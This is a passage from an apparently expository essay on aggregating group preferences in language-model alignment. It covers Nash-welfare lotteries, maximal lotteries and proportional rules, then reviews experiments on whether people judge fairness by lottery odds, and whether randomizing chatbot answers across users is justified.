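Blair and Larson turn the lottery into a text generator by first listing the possible statements as a tree in which each branch adds a token. They solve for p*, then set the probability of each next token to its share of the probability that p* places on the current branch. Sampling one token at a time reproduces p* exactly.

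The tree soon becomes unmanageable, since three choices at each of 50 steps give more than 10²³ statements. They therefore propose choosing whole blocks of tokens at a time, which leaves fewer statements. The result is still in the core relative to the remaining statements, but the loss in Nash welfare can be arbitrarily large if the excluded statements include one that everybody values highly.

They tested the lottery on a tree of 81 statements, using random vectors to represent people and tokens and a parameter to control how polarized the people are. For each coalition, they calculated the largest factor by which it could raise all its members' expected utilities at once with its share of the probability. A factor above 1 means the coalition can block. In the 60/40 case, the largest factor is 1.5 if the policy always answers C and 1.2 for the even mixture.

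The Nash lottery's factor stayed at 1 at every level of polarization. As polarization grew, a uniform lottery became easier for coalitions to block, and the single statement with the highest total utility became very easy to block. The theorem implies the result for the Nash lottery, so the test checks the calculation. It doesn't show whether real people would accept such a lottery.

Blair and Larson's choice of utility scale also favors lotteries. Suppose a partisan statement has a probability of 0.5 under one person's model and 0.01 under another's, a second statement has these probabilities reversed, and a compromise has 0.1 under both. If utility is the probability itself, an even lottery between the partisan statements gives each person an expected utility of 0.255, so both prefer it to the compromise. If utility is instead the logarithm of the probability, the lottery averages −2.65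 and the compromise scores −2.30, so both prefer the compromise. Blair and Larson use logarithms when they evaluate a single statement and probabilities when they evaluate a lottery, because Nash welfare requires utilities that aren't negative. Their experiments don't test whether either scale describes people's attitudes to gambles.

For uses that need one statement, they search the tree for the text whose lowest log utility is highest, mainly using beam search, which extends a few of the most promising partial texts at each step. They score a finished statement by its highest perplexity under any person's model, which is the perplexity for the least satisfied person. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means that the model gives the text's tokens higher probability on average.

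On three issues with Llama 3.1 8B, beam search averaged 2.87, a method that looks a few tokens ahead averaged 4.18, and picking the best of four ordinary samples averaged 6.35. The Habermas Machine drafts statements and improves them through critiques and votes. A prompted version scored 9.67 and the original scored 15.69, although a different model had written the original's statements.

Beam search has a built-in advantage because it optimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures, using the same model. In the appendix to an earlier version of the paper, Blair and Larson repeated the comparison with Gemma 2 9B as the generator. The best of 50 samples scored 7.43 and beam search 7.84, where lower is better. When Llama graded the same statements, the best of 50 scored 7.58 and beam search 10.16, and even the best of five scored 7.67. GPT-4.1, ranking the statements on each person's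 behalf, also ranked the best of 50 higher.

There is also some evidence that these model probabilities reflect what people think. Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had written opinions on abortion and each rated five statements. The model's probabilities for the statements correlated with the ratings, and more strongly when the model saw more of a person's opinion, though Blair and Larson describe the correlation as still somewhat low.

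The perplexity results all concern single statements. The lottery's core guarantee is ex ante, since in the 60/40 case one group still gets 0 whichever answer comes up. The search for a single statement targets a realized outcome, but it is approximate and so has no guarantee. Blair and Larson also suggest treating the outputs as material for discussion instead of binding decisions, which makes a bad draw less harmful.

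### Maximal lotteries

In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose replacing the usual training on a reward model with a maximal lottery, a rule from voting theory. The rule needs no utilities, only the number of people who prefer each response to each other one. It can be explained with a game in which two players each name a response without knowing the other's choice. A person drawn at random from the population then picks the response they prefer, and the player who named it wins. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing responses at random that does at least as well as any opponent on average.

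Let M_ab be the number of people who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. A lottery π is maximal if the average of M_ab is at least 0 when a is drawn from π and b from any other lottery. Finding a maximal lottery is again a linear program.

If one response beats every other in a majority vote, it is a Condorcet winner, and the best strategy is to choose it every time. In the 60/40 case, P beats both Q and C by 60 to 40, so the maximal lottery always returns P and group B gets nothing. The method randomizes only when there is no Condorcet winner.

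Majority preferences can run in a circle even when each person's ranking is consistent. Suppose Ana ranks three colors, from best to worst, as red, blue, green, while Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. By two votes to one, red beats blue, blue beats green, and green beats red. Any player who always names one color will lose to an opponent who names the color that beats it.

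A lottery avoids this. Against an opponent who names red, the player needs to say green at least as often as blue. Against blue, the player needs to say red at least as often as green, and against green, blue at least as often as red. All three conditions hold only if the player says each color with probability one-third.

When majorities are unequal, each color's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose red beats blue by 10 percentage points, blue beats green by 20, and green beats red by 30. The maximal lottery then gives blue 1/2, red 1/3 and green 1/6. These probabilities only ensure that the opponent has no winning reply. They don't measure support, since green has the biggest victory but the smallest probability.

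Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback, an existing training method built on a similar game, leads to a maximal lottery if people who are indifferent choose at random. To test the idea, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a small model, to name a favorite color using 2,048 simulated comparisons. In one population, two out of five people ranked the colors red, green, blue, and the other three ranked them blue, red, green. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback produced a model that nearly always answered red, although most people ranked blue first.

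Ordinary training favored red because pooled rewards follow the Borda count. Red wins 70% of its comparisons in this population because everybody ranks it above green, and blue wins 60%. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed green, ordinary training switched to blue. The method based on maximal lotteries nearly always answered blue, with or without green.

In a population with cyclic preferences, the method answered each color about a third of the time, whereas ordinary training settled on green. If two responses are tied, small accidents of training can decide which one the model always gives, so a developer has a reason to use a lottery even without caring about fairness between groups.

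The guarantee is ex ante because it compares lotteries before the draw. In the three-person cycle, two of the three people prefer a particular other color no matter which one is drawn. The lottery also doesn't protect minorities. With two responses, the majority's favorite has probability 1 whether the minority is 49% or 1%.

### Random dictatorship and proportional alignment

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses a weakness shared by ordinary training without a penalty and Nash learning. If support for a response rises from 49.9% to 50.1%, both methods switch from never giving that response to always giving it. Kim and colleagues want the probability of each response to follow the share of the population that supports it.

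The simplest rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and gives everybody that person's first choice. In the 60/40 case, the model answers P 60% of the time and Q 40% of the time. Nobody gains by lying about their first choice, since lying can only lower the chance of getting it. The model's answers also reproduce the mix of first choices in the population, an aim that some researchers call distributional pluralism.

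A developer who wants to use random dictatorship has to know people's first choices, but Kim and colleagues point out that different populations can produce identical comparisons. Suppose that half of one population ranks three responses P, C, Q and the other half ranks them Q, C, P. In a second population, half rank them C, P, Q and the other half rank them Q, P, C. Every pair of responses splits 50–50 in both populations, so anonymous comparisons can't distinguish them. Yet half of the first population wants P most and nobody wants C most, while half of the second wants C most and nobody wants P most.

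The data do set an upper limit on each share. If 60% of people prefer P to Q, then at most 40% can have Q as their first choice. Kim and colleagues define u_i as the smallest share of people who prefer response i to some other response, so that u_i is the most that i's first-choice share could be. Their rule gives each response a probability proportional to its limit:

π(y_i) = u_i / (u_1 + … + u_M), where M is the number of responses.

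If P and Q are the only responses, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule matches random dictatorship exactly. If C is added, its limit is 0.4 because it loses to P by 40 to 60, although it is nobody's first choice. The limits now add up to 1.4, and the rule gives P 42.9% and Q and C 28.6% each. Each group's favorite gets 1/1.4, or about 71%, of the probability that proportionality requires. Kim and colleagues prove that one over the sum of the limits is always a lower bound on this ratio, and a developer can calculate this bound from the data.

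No method that uses only pairwise data could always do much better. If there are three responses and every pair is split 50–50, some response must get a probability of 1/3 or less. Half the population might still rank that response first, since this is consistent with the data. Its proportional share would then be 1/2, and it would get at most two-thirds of that. For M responses, Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pairwise data can guarantee more than 2/M of the proportional share in every population.

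People can also influence the result by misreporting their lower choices. If the members of A claimed to like C least, C would lose every comparison, its limit would fall to 0, and P's probability would rise from 42.9% to 60%. The rule prevents a group with a share w of the population from raising its favorite's probability above (w + 1)/2. The paper's tighter bound for this case is 60%, which equals A's share.

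Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee every group some fraction of its proportional share and always choose a Condorcet winner. They therefore add a parameter β that multiplies each probability by exp(βu_i) before rescaling. At β = 0 the rule is unchanged, and as β grows it approaches a deterministic rule that chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one. With only P and Q in the 60/40 case, β = 10 would give P a probability of about 92%.

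They tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured proportionality by the smallest ratio of a film's probability to its share of first choices, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary training and Nash learning both scored 0, because each never recommended at least one film that was someone's first choice. The proportional rule scored 0.49, but people preferred its recommendations to a film picked at random only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for ordinary training. When one group misreported its preferences, its favorite film's probability rose on average by 0.061 under ordinary training, by 0.012 under Nash learning and by less than 0.001 under the proportional rule with β = 1.

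The results were weaker when they trained a language model, Qwen2.5-3B. On questions about favorite colors, with ten options and 1,000 simulated evaluators, the rule scored 0.088 for proportionality, meaning that the worst-served group's favorite had less than a tenth of the probability it was due. DPO, a common method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, scored 0. But its answers beat the untrained model's 86% of the time, compared with 62% for the proportional rule.

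On a larger dataset of instructions, the rule scored 0.14 and DPO scored 0.13 when the groups differed in the expertise they wanted. When they differed in the style they wanted, the rule scored 0.50 and DPO scored 0.38. GPT-4.1 made the comparisons and classified the outputs, which Kim and colleagues say added noise.

Proportionality is also an ex ante property, since it concerns the chance that a group's favorite is chosen. It covers only first choices, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. If C were worth 9 to both groups, random dictatorship would still never choose it, and A would expect 6 and B 4. Both would get 9 if the model always answered C, so random dictatorship can violate ex ante Pareto even though every answer it gives is some group's favorite.

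### The 60/40 case under each method

The table shows what each method would do in the 60/40 case. The last column gives the smaller of the two groups' rewards, averaged over draws, assuming that one draw covers everyone.

| Method | P | Q | C | Expected reward, A (60%) | Expected reward, B (40%) | Maximin ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt mixture | 50% | 50% | 0% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Nash welfare (ex ante core) | 60% | 40% | 0% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
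| Search for one egalitarian statement | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Random dictatorship | 60% | 40% | 0% | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Proportional rule from pairwise data | 42.9% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 5.43 | 4 | 1.14 |

The proportional rule scores above 0 ex post only because we can't rule out from pairwise data that some people want C most. Because of this uncertainty, A's expected reward is 5.43, compared with 6 under random dictatorship. B's expected reward is the same under both rules, because the extra chance of C exactly makes up for the smaller chance of Q.

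Nash welfare and random dictatorship produce the same lottery here but respond differently when the size of the rewards changes. If C were worth 9 to both groups, the prompt mixture, Nash welfare and the egalitarian search would always answer C. The maximal lottery would still always answer P, and random dictatorship and the proportional rule would keep the probabilities in the table, because nobody's ranking has changed. Ignoring the size of rewards is a strength if a developer doubts that a learned score of 9 means anything, but a serious flaw if both groups really would be much happier with C.

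## What people choose when a lottery is the fair option

A developer who adopts a prompt mixture or random dictatorship assumes that people judge fairness by the odds. Economists have tested this assumption in experiments with small sums of money. Many participants valued equal chances, some enough to turn down a larger prize. But many who valued equal chances abandoned the odds they had set once they learned part of the result.

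### Dividing lottery tickets before and after the draw

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. Each task involved two poor families in Kenya and 20 lottery tickets. The family holding the one winning ticket would receive a $10 donation through the charity GiveDirectly. A computer had already divided ten of the tickets, for example giving 8 to family A and 2 to family B, and the participant divided the other ten. Participants saw photographs of a group of similar families but didn't know which of them were A and B, so they had no reason to favor either.

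In some tasks, participants divided their ten tickets between the families before the draw. In others, they first learned that the winning ticket was one of their own, so the computer's tickets had already lost. If the computer has given family A 8 tickets and family B 2, a participant who decides before the draw can equalize the families' chances by giving A 2 tickets and B 8. After learning that the computer's tickets have lost, a participant can equalize the chances only by giving each family 5.

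Andreoni and colleagues call the first division ex ante fair and the second ex post fair. Their "ex post" is narrower than the ex post welfare defined earlier. Whatever the participant does, one family gets $10 and the other gets nothing, so ex post maximin is always 0. Both divisions equalize the families' chances and differ only in how much of the draw has already happened.

Most participants equalized the chances that remained when they decided. Before the draw, about 64% of choices were ex ante fair, offsetting the computer's division, and 8% were 5–5 splits. When participants knew that the winning ticket was one of theirs, about 30% of choices still offset the computer's division, and about 43% were 5–5 splits.

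The experiment then tested whether people would undo their own decisions. In the last four of eight rounds, participants divided their tickets before the draw, learned whether one of those tickets had won, and were unexpectedly allowed to change the division. The 71 participants who had previously seen only tasks set before the draw changed 68% of the choices they could change, usually to 5–5. Across all four versions of the experiment, the most common pattern, at 44%, was an ex ante fair division followed by a switch to 5–5. In 17% of cases, participants chose the ex ante fair division and kept it, as Machina's mother would. The switching pattern persisted among participants who had practiced both kinds of task.

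Switching undoes the even chance that the original division gave each family. If the computer's tickets are split 8–2 in favor of family A, a participant can make the chances even by planning a 2–8 split. But if the participant switches to 5–5 whenever the computer's tickets lose, A's overall chance is ½ × 80% + ½ × 50% = 65%.

### Turning down a larger prize

A preference for equal odds could be a way of breaking a tie, so Andreoni and colleagues measured how much prize money participants would give up for it. After dividing their tickets, participants could raise the prize by giving all ten tickets to the family they had treated less favorably. They refused in 75% of cases when the bonus was 10 cents, and in 47% of cases when it was $5, which would have increased the original prize by half.

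Suppose the computer splits its tickets 7–3 and the participant responds with 3–7, so that each family expects $5. To take the $5 bonus, the participant must instead give all ten of their tickets to A, which then holds 17 of the 20. A then expects $12.75 and B expects $2.25. The bonus is better by Harsanyi's sum, because the expected total rises from $10 to $15. It makes no difference under ex post maximin, since the loser gets nothing either way. It is worse under maximin over expected rewards, because the smaller expectation falls from $5 to $2.25.

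The refusals are therefore good evidence that people give Diamond's "fair shake" some value of its own. They also suggest that some people care about it a great deal, because accepting the $5 bonus at these odds would raise the sum of the square roots of expected rewards from 4.47 to 5.07, and that measure also favors equal chances. However, participants gave up somebody else's money. They also weren't offered a certain compromise like C, so we don't know whether they would have preferred an even chance of $10 for each family to a sure $4 for both.

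### Inconsistency or a simple rule

One explanation for the switching is that people care about the families' expected rewards but recompute them after each piece of news. A language model that recomputes maximin in the middle of a reply makes the same mistake. The other explanation is that people follow a simple rule, such as "treat equally deserving people equally," and apply it to each decision separately. Andreoni and colleagues describe this kind of deontological ethics (one based on rules and duties) as naive because people who follow it don't consider how their decisions combine.

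Both explanations predict the switch, but they differ on two further choices. The table also includes people who keep to their original plan.

| Explanation | Changes the division after the news | Wants to give up the option to change | Plan made in advance for the case where one's own ticket wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing expected rewards | Yes | Yes, if aware of the habit | Keep the original division |
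| Simple rule of equal treatment | Yes | No | Switch to 5–5 |
| Keeping to the plan | No | Indifferent | Keep the original division |

In the commitment test, 72 participants first went through four rounds in which they could change their divisions. In the next four, they could give up that option in advance. They gave it up 41% of the time, kept it 30%, and said they didn't care 29%. The participants who gave it up were mostly not the ones who had switched, which weakens the support these totals seem to give the first explanation. Participants who had twice gone from an ex ante fair division to 5–5 kept the option more than half the time and gave it up only 17% of the time. Those who had never changed a division gave it up more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid entering the same answer twice. When participants kept the option, they used it in 85% of the cases where they could.

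In the planning test, 46 participants stated before the draw what they wanted to happen if the winning ticket turned out to be theirs. Their original division had already assigned every ticket to a family, so someone who cared about the overall odds would have repeated it. But 57% of the plans called for 5–5, and only 16% were ex ante fair, compared with 66% of the original divisions. The plans closely matched what other participants did when they unexpectedly learned that the winning ticket was theirs.

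Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a stable preference for a simple rule, with some inconsistency. In a survey after the experiment, participants who had switched usually said that they were equalizing the families' chances both times, and none mentioned a conflict. The survey is weak evidence on its own. The tests also don't establish whether people had worked out the combined odds, or whether they would defend the rule after seeing that it gives one family a 65% chance.

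Either answer weakens Diamond's example as support for maximin over expected rewards. If people prefer the coin because they equalize whatever chances are in front of them, their preference doesn't show that they care about each person's expected reward over the whole procedure. A defender of ex ante welfare can reply that people who understood the combined odds would keep to the plan. That is an argument about what people should choose. The 17% who kept to the plan give it only modest support as a description of what people do choose.

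The results also suggest that surveying users about a lottery before launch could overstate how satisfied the same users will be with their replies. People who approve of even odds between P and Q beforehand may still want a correction after Q comes up, and see both judgments as applying the same principle.

### Dividing the prize

An additional experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, with 61 participants, bears more directly on the dispute between the two welfare measures. Here the $10 could be split. The computer chose one division (say, $8 for A and $2 for B), the participant chose another, and a coin toss decided which of them to carry out.

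| Participant's division | Expected reward, A | Expected reward, B | Maximin ex ante | Maximin ex post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 to A, $8 to B | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 |
| $3 to A, $7 to B | $5.50 | $4.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| $5 to each | $6.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 | $3.50 |

Before the toss, ex ante maximin favors reversing the computer's division, while ex post maximin favors an equal split. After the toss has selected the participant's division, both rules favor the equal split because no uncertainty is left.

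Before the toss, participants most often reversed the computer's division, as ex ante maximin recommends, though this choice led by a smaller margin than in the ticket experiment. When participants could revise, they reversed the division and then switched to an equal split in 26% of cases, and chose an equal split both times, as ex post maximin recommends, in another 26%. In 14% of cases they partly offset the computer's division and kept that choice, and in 9% they fully reversed it and kept that choice.

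Of these experiments, this one comes closest to asking people to choose between the two orders of calculation, and the participants divided between them. But some of the equal splits may come from people who evaluate each final result separately and distort the probabilities, so that two 50% chances feel like more than one certainty. They would like even odds in the ticket task and an equal split here without ever comparing the families' expected rewards. Andreoni and colleagues think their participants may include both types.

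### Sharing chances with a stranger

The participants in San Diego divided chances between other people. When choosers have something to lose, fairness conflicts with self-interest. Economists study this conflict with the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a prize to share with a recipient who has no say.

Krawczyk and Le Lec (2010), in *‘Give me a chance!’ An experiment in social decision under risk*, a paper that Le Lec (2019) reprinted in *Essais en économie expérimentale et comportementale*, had 128 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam. Each dictator divided ten tokens in three kinds of game. When both prizes were €20, the games worked as follows:

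- Sure money: each token was worth €2 to whoever held it.
- Exclusive chances: each token gave its holder a 10% chance of €20, and exactly one of the two players won.
- Independent chances: each token again gave a 10% chance of €20, but each player had a separate draw, so both could win or both could lose.

A dictator who keeps 7 tokens expects €14 and leaves the recipient an expected €6 in every game. Someone who cares only about expected rewards should therefore give away the same number of tokens in all three. Someone who cares only about final results, and prefers to be the winner, should give away nothing under exclusive chances, because one player always gets €20 and the other gets nothing. Similarly, no mixture of responses can improve on the best single response under ex post welfare.

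About half the dictators were entirely selfish. When both prizes were €20, the 35 who gave at least one token in some sure-money game gave an average of 2.43 tokens as sure money, 1.98 as independent chances, where both players could win, and 1.34 as exclusive chances, where only one could. Concern for final results alone can't explain why they shared exclusive chances, and concern for expected rewards alone can't explain why they shared more when the chances were independent. The difference between the two lotteries was only borderline significant (p = 0.05) in the main test. Selecting dictators who gave sure money also tends to exaggerate how much less they gave in the lotteries, although it doesn't obviously bias the comparison between the two lotteries.

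Krawczyk and Le Lec then classified these 35 people with generous criteria. About 32% fitted only a concern for chances, 15% fitted only a concern for results, 25% fitted either, and 28% fitted neither. They suggest that some dictators have another motive and give a token or two just to look decent. That would explain small gifts under exclusive chances even if those dictators did not believe in fair odds.

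### A dispute over how to read the evidence

Brock, Lange and Ozbay (2012), in *Dictating the Risk*, found a similar willingness to share chances. Half of their 152 participants at the University of Maryland were dictators, who each divided 100 tokens worth $10 in total. When the tokens were chances of winning the $10, which only one of the two players could win, 43% of dictators gave some away. The average gift was 18 tokens, not significantly different from the 21 given in the ordinary game with sure money.

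Two other tasks kept the dictator's own money certain and made only the recipient's uncertain. Each token given away cost the dictator 10 cents and bought the recipient either a 1% chance of $10 or a 2% chance of $5. Dictators gave less in these tasks than in the ordinary game, although each token had the same expected value to the recipient. Brock and colleagues concluded that people care about both chances and results, so neither ex ante nor ex post welfare alone describes their choices.

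Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in *Dictating the Risk*, a comment on the paper of the same name, accept that both concerns probably matter but dispute that this experiment shows it. They point out that the closest comparisons, between sure money and the two games in which both players faced a lottery, produced no significant difference. They also argue that a 1% chance of $10 may be worth less than 10 cents to someone who dislikes risk. A dictator who cared only about chances, but valued them as a cautious recipient would, might then give less because giving did less good. Freundt and Lange (2017) agree that risk aversion may strongly affect generosity, and note that Brock and colleagues have published a reply.

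The third objection is that recipients in Maryland learned only their final payment. Someone who got nothing in a lottery couldn't tell a selfish dictator from bad luck, so a dictator could be selfish without appearing to be. Krawczyk and Le Lec support this with the task in which each token bought a 2% chance of $5. Giving 50 tokens there guaranteed each player $5, like an equal split in the ordinary game, but dictators did so only half as often. In the Amsterdam experiment, recipients learned what the dictator had decided in the round that counted.

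The operator of a language model has the same cover, because a user can't infer the odds from one reply.

The two experiments also had different results on whether people care if draws are shared or independent. Dictators in Amsterdam gave more when the draws were independent, while those in Maryland gave about the same either way. Neither experiment tested more than two people at a time. Neither included an impartial chooser, so every gift reflected both the dictator's view of fairness and their willingness to pay for it.

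### Bad luck that nobody chose

Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013), in *Just Luck*, asked whether people would correct an unequal result after a risk had played out. Many participants considered only whether everyone had had the same opportunities beforehand, but most favored some redistribution afterward. Many also distinguished between inequality caused by luck and inequality caused by people's own choices. These findings held for both participants with money at stake and impartial observers.

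Users who receive a sampled reply have usually not chosen to gamble, and people were more willing to correct losses from gambles the loser hadn't chosen. But a user who got a useful answer can't transfer part of its value to a user who got a bad one, as a lottery winner can with money. The nearest equivalent is to favor the loser in a later draw or to offer a compromise answer alongside the sampled one.

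People also react to the chances others give them. Krawczyk and Le Lec describe earlier work by Bolton and colleagues on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing. When the players divided chances of a prize, recipients tended to reject offers that gave them too small a chance. These recipients knew their odds and could refuse them, but a chatbot's users usually don't know their odds or even that there was a lottery.

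Researchers disagree about whether people object to random assignment itself. Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported in 2019 that people often disapprove of an experiment that randomly assigns one of two policies, even when they would accept either policy for everyone. Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn concluded instead that people dislike an experiment no more than they dislike the worst policy in it.

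If Meyer and colleagues are right, people may object even to a lottery between two answers that every user would accept. If Mislavsky and colleagues are right, the objections depend on the answers, so an operator randomizing between D and E, which give each group at least 3, would have less to worry about than one randomizing between P and Q, since each group finds one of those worthless. Both lines of research study experiments, which people may tolerate because they show which policy works better. Users who lose a lottery adopted for fairness don't get that benefit.

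## Whether randomizing across users is an acceptable way to serve groups

Experiments can show whether people will put up with a lottery, but an operator also needs a good reason to run one. The argument for serving groups by drawing answers at random has four premises:

- Equal claims: neither group has a stronger claim to its favorite answer than the other.
- No shared answer: no single reply would serve both groups as well as the draw.
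- Unknown group: the operator doesn't know which group a user belongs to, or shouldn't act on it.
- Value of a chance: having had a chance of the preferred answer is worth something, even to a user who didn't get it.

If all of these are true, an operator who can't give every user their favorite answer should at least give every user a chance of getting it. Whether they are true depends on the request. The table applies them to a question of taste, a contested moral question, a factual question, and a borderline request that some groups want the model to refuse.

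| Request | Equal claims | No shared answer | Unknown group | Value of a chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A film to watch tonight | True | False if the reply can name several films | False if the user can say | Small |
| Whether assisted dying should be legal | Doubtful | False if the reply can set out both sides | Often true | Doubtful |
| Whether vaccines cause autism | False | False | Irrelevant | None |
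| A crude joke about a religion | Doubtful | Often true | False, since the user has asked for it | None |

### What each group can claim

Fans of comedies and fans of thrillers have equally good claims to a useful suggestion, though neither claim is very strong. When users ask about assisted dying, it's harder to say what they have a claim to. A supporter of legalization can reasonably expect a fair account of the arguments for it, but not that the model will agree. If users have a claim to a fair account, a reply that argues only for the other side doesn't meet that claim at all, and the chance that it could have argued for their side does little to make up for this.

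Some parents would like to hear that vaccines cause autism. If annotators shared that wish, the false answer would get a high group reward, and maximin over expected rewards could then select a policy that sometimes gives it. But the true answer helps these parents decide correctly whether to vaccinate, whichever answer they hoped for. Maximin takes the group rewards as given, so a developer has to exclude such answers before training.

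In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if evidence conclusively verifies it or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. A developer could limit lotteries to questions with several reasonable answers and no correct one. But because agreement alone can make an answer reasonable, a popular falsehood might qualify. Sorensen and colleagues allow additional restrictions, such as safety, and a developer would also need one for accuracy.

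The joke raises a different problem. People who object to jokes about religion seldom ask for them, so they want the model to refuse other people. If 1,000 users ask for the joke and all of them would enjoy it, a model that refuses half the time disappoints about 500 of them, while the objectors gain only the knowledge that it told half as many jokes. Even that reduction soon disappears if users ask again. The operator has to decide whether the objectors have any say over what other people receive. If they do, the model should always refuse, and otherwise it should tell the joke. Refusing at random follows neither principle, though a milder joke might be a tolerable compromise.

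### Replies that cover several views

Even when two groups have equal claims, choosing between them at random is unnecessary if one reply can satisfy both. Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways for a model to reflect diverse views. In Overton pluralism, the model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. In steerable pluralism, it answers from a specified perspective. In distributional pluralism, it gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

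Wu and Bodhwani (2026) illustrate the three forms of pluralism in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton reply covers broad expansion, expansion with exemptions, and keeping the current access. A model steered to prioritize people with limited mobility answers from that standpoint. If 50%, 30% and 20% of the population hold the three positions, a distributionally pluralistic model gives the three answers in those proportions.

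A compromise differs from all three. It would recommend expansion with exemptions, which the strongest supporters and opponents of car-free streets might both reject. An Overton reply explains each position without choosing between them. Like C in the running example, a compromise or an Overton reply beats the lottery on both measures if it gives each group more than 5.

A reply covering both sides may not be worth more than 5. A group may value hearing its own arguments presented fairly, or it may resent the space given to its opponents. Annotators from each group could settle this by comparing an Overton reply with a partisan one. On a contested moral question, though, the Overton reply also helps users judge the issue for themselves, a benefit that such comparisons may miss. Sorensen and colleagues cite research that language models often give advice confidently but inconsistently, and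 that this affects users' judgments. A lottery between partisan answers would deliberately produce this inconsistency.

Overton replies require someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a bad decision can make a fringe view look as well supported as an established one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the reply could state how much support each answer has, but they note that models as of 2024 struggled to do this. Overton replies suit the question of assisted dying better than the question of vaccines, where a list of views would mislead.

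The reply also has to be long enough to hold several answers. A model that must book one restaurant or produce one picture can't cover every reasonable option. One researcher interviewed by Reif and colleagues wondered whether a model asked for a picture of a man would always show a white man with short hair. Varying the pictures at random is an acceptable way to avoid this, because each picture can show only one man, none of the possible pictures is wrong, and most users have no strong claim to a particular one.

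### Matching a population's answers

Distributional pluralism can seem to treat groups fairly, because each group's view appears in proportion to the group's share of the population. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating or studying a population, as when a researcher tests a survey on a model before giving it to people. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be inaccurate in that setting, but this reason doesn't apply when a person asks for advice.

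Wu and Bodhwani show that a model can match a population's overall answer frequencies while misrepresenting each group within it. In their hypothetical yes-or-no question, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large second group choose yes. A model that answered yes 20% of the time for the first group and 80% for the second would match the combined population exactly, with half of its answers yes, but misrepresent each group by 60 percentage points. A model that answered yes half the time for both groups would also match the population exactly, but misrepresent each group by 30 points.

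The running example shows the same pattern in rewards. Every policy in the table gives P in half of all replies.

| Policy | Expected reward, A | Expected reward, B |
|---|---|---|
| P to group A, Q to group B | 10 | 10 |
| Even draw for every user | 5 | 5 |
| Q to group A, P to group B | 0 | 0 |

Matching the population's frequencies can reduce the number of people who get what they want. In the earlier 60/40 case, a model that matches the groups' shares satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of users, while always answering P would satisfy 60%. The lottery gives B's members some chance of getting Q, but it also gives Q to many members of A, who prefer P.

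Sorensen and colleagues point out that proportional answers make a harmful opinion more frequent when more people hold it, and that a general-purpose model has no obvious target population. A developer could exclude unreasonable answers before matching frequencies, but would still have to decide whether a chatbot used in many countries should reflect each country, all its users or the whole world.

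### Giving each user the answer they ask for

Randomizing is second best when steerable pluralism, the first row of the table, is possible. If an operator knows which group a user belongs to and may act on it, it can give P to A and Q to B, and each group gets 10. A lottery that ignores group can't give both groups more than 5.

The operator doesn't need to know every user's preference. Suppose that 40% of each group's members say what they want and get it, while the rest get an even draw. Each group then expects 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. If the remaining users get the compromise instead, each group expects 6.4. If 90% of users say what they want, each group expects 9.5 with the draw and 9.4 with the compromise. The argument about lotteries concerns only users who haven't stated a preference, and it matters less as their number falls.

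For a film, the model can ask whether the user would like a comedy or a thriller. This takes a few seconds and gives the user a better than 50% chance of getting the kind they want. The user who wants a joke has already said so, so the only dispute is whether other people may object. The vaccine question has the same correct answer for everybody, so telling a parent what they want to hear would be a mistake even if the parent asked for it.

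A user may want the model to argue one side on assisted dying, perhaps to prepare for a debate, and steering is useful for that. It's more troubling if the model guesses a user's politics and adjusts its answer without saying so, because the user could mistake agreement for independent support. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broadly defined attributes risk stereotyping people and obscuring the differences among them.

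Guessing can also be unfair to one group. If a model correctly identifies 90% of A's members but only 40% of B's, and gives the rest the other group's favorite, A expects 9 and B expects 4. B would do better with the draw, which gives it 5. Even when a model identifies 80% of both groups, the same 20% of users may get the wrong answer to every question because their writing resembles the other group's.

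### Lotteries for scarce goods

A stronger argument for deliberate randomness concerns goods that can't go to everyone who deserves them. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, apply Broome's account of claims to algorithms that allocate jobs, medical treatment and welfare benefits. They stress that stronger claims earn a greater chance but shouldn't completely override weaker ones. An algorithm that always picks the highest-scoring candidates gives everyone below the cutoff the same zero chance, however much their claims differ.

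On this view, a lottery is fairer even for a single decision, but the argument is stronger when there are many. Jain and colleagues report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor for automated hiring tools. If many employers rank candidates the same way, the same people lose everywhere. Kathleen Creel, a coauthor, had earlier written with Deborah Hellman about decision-makers whose errors fall on the same people.

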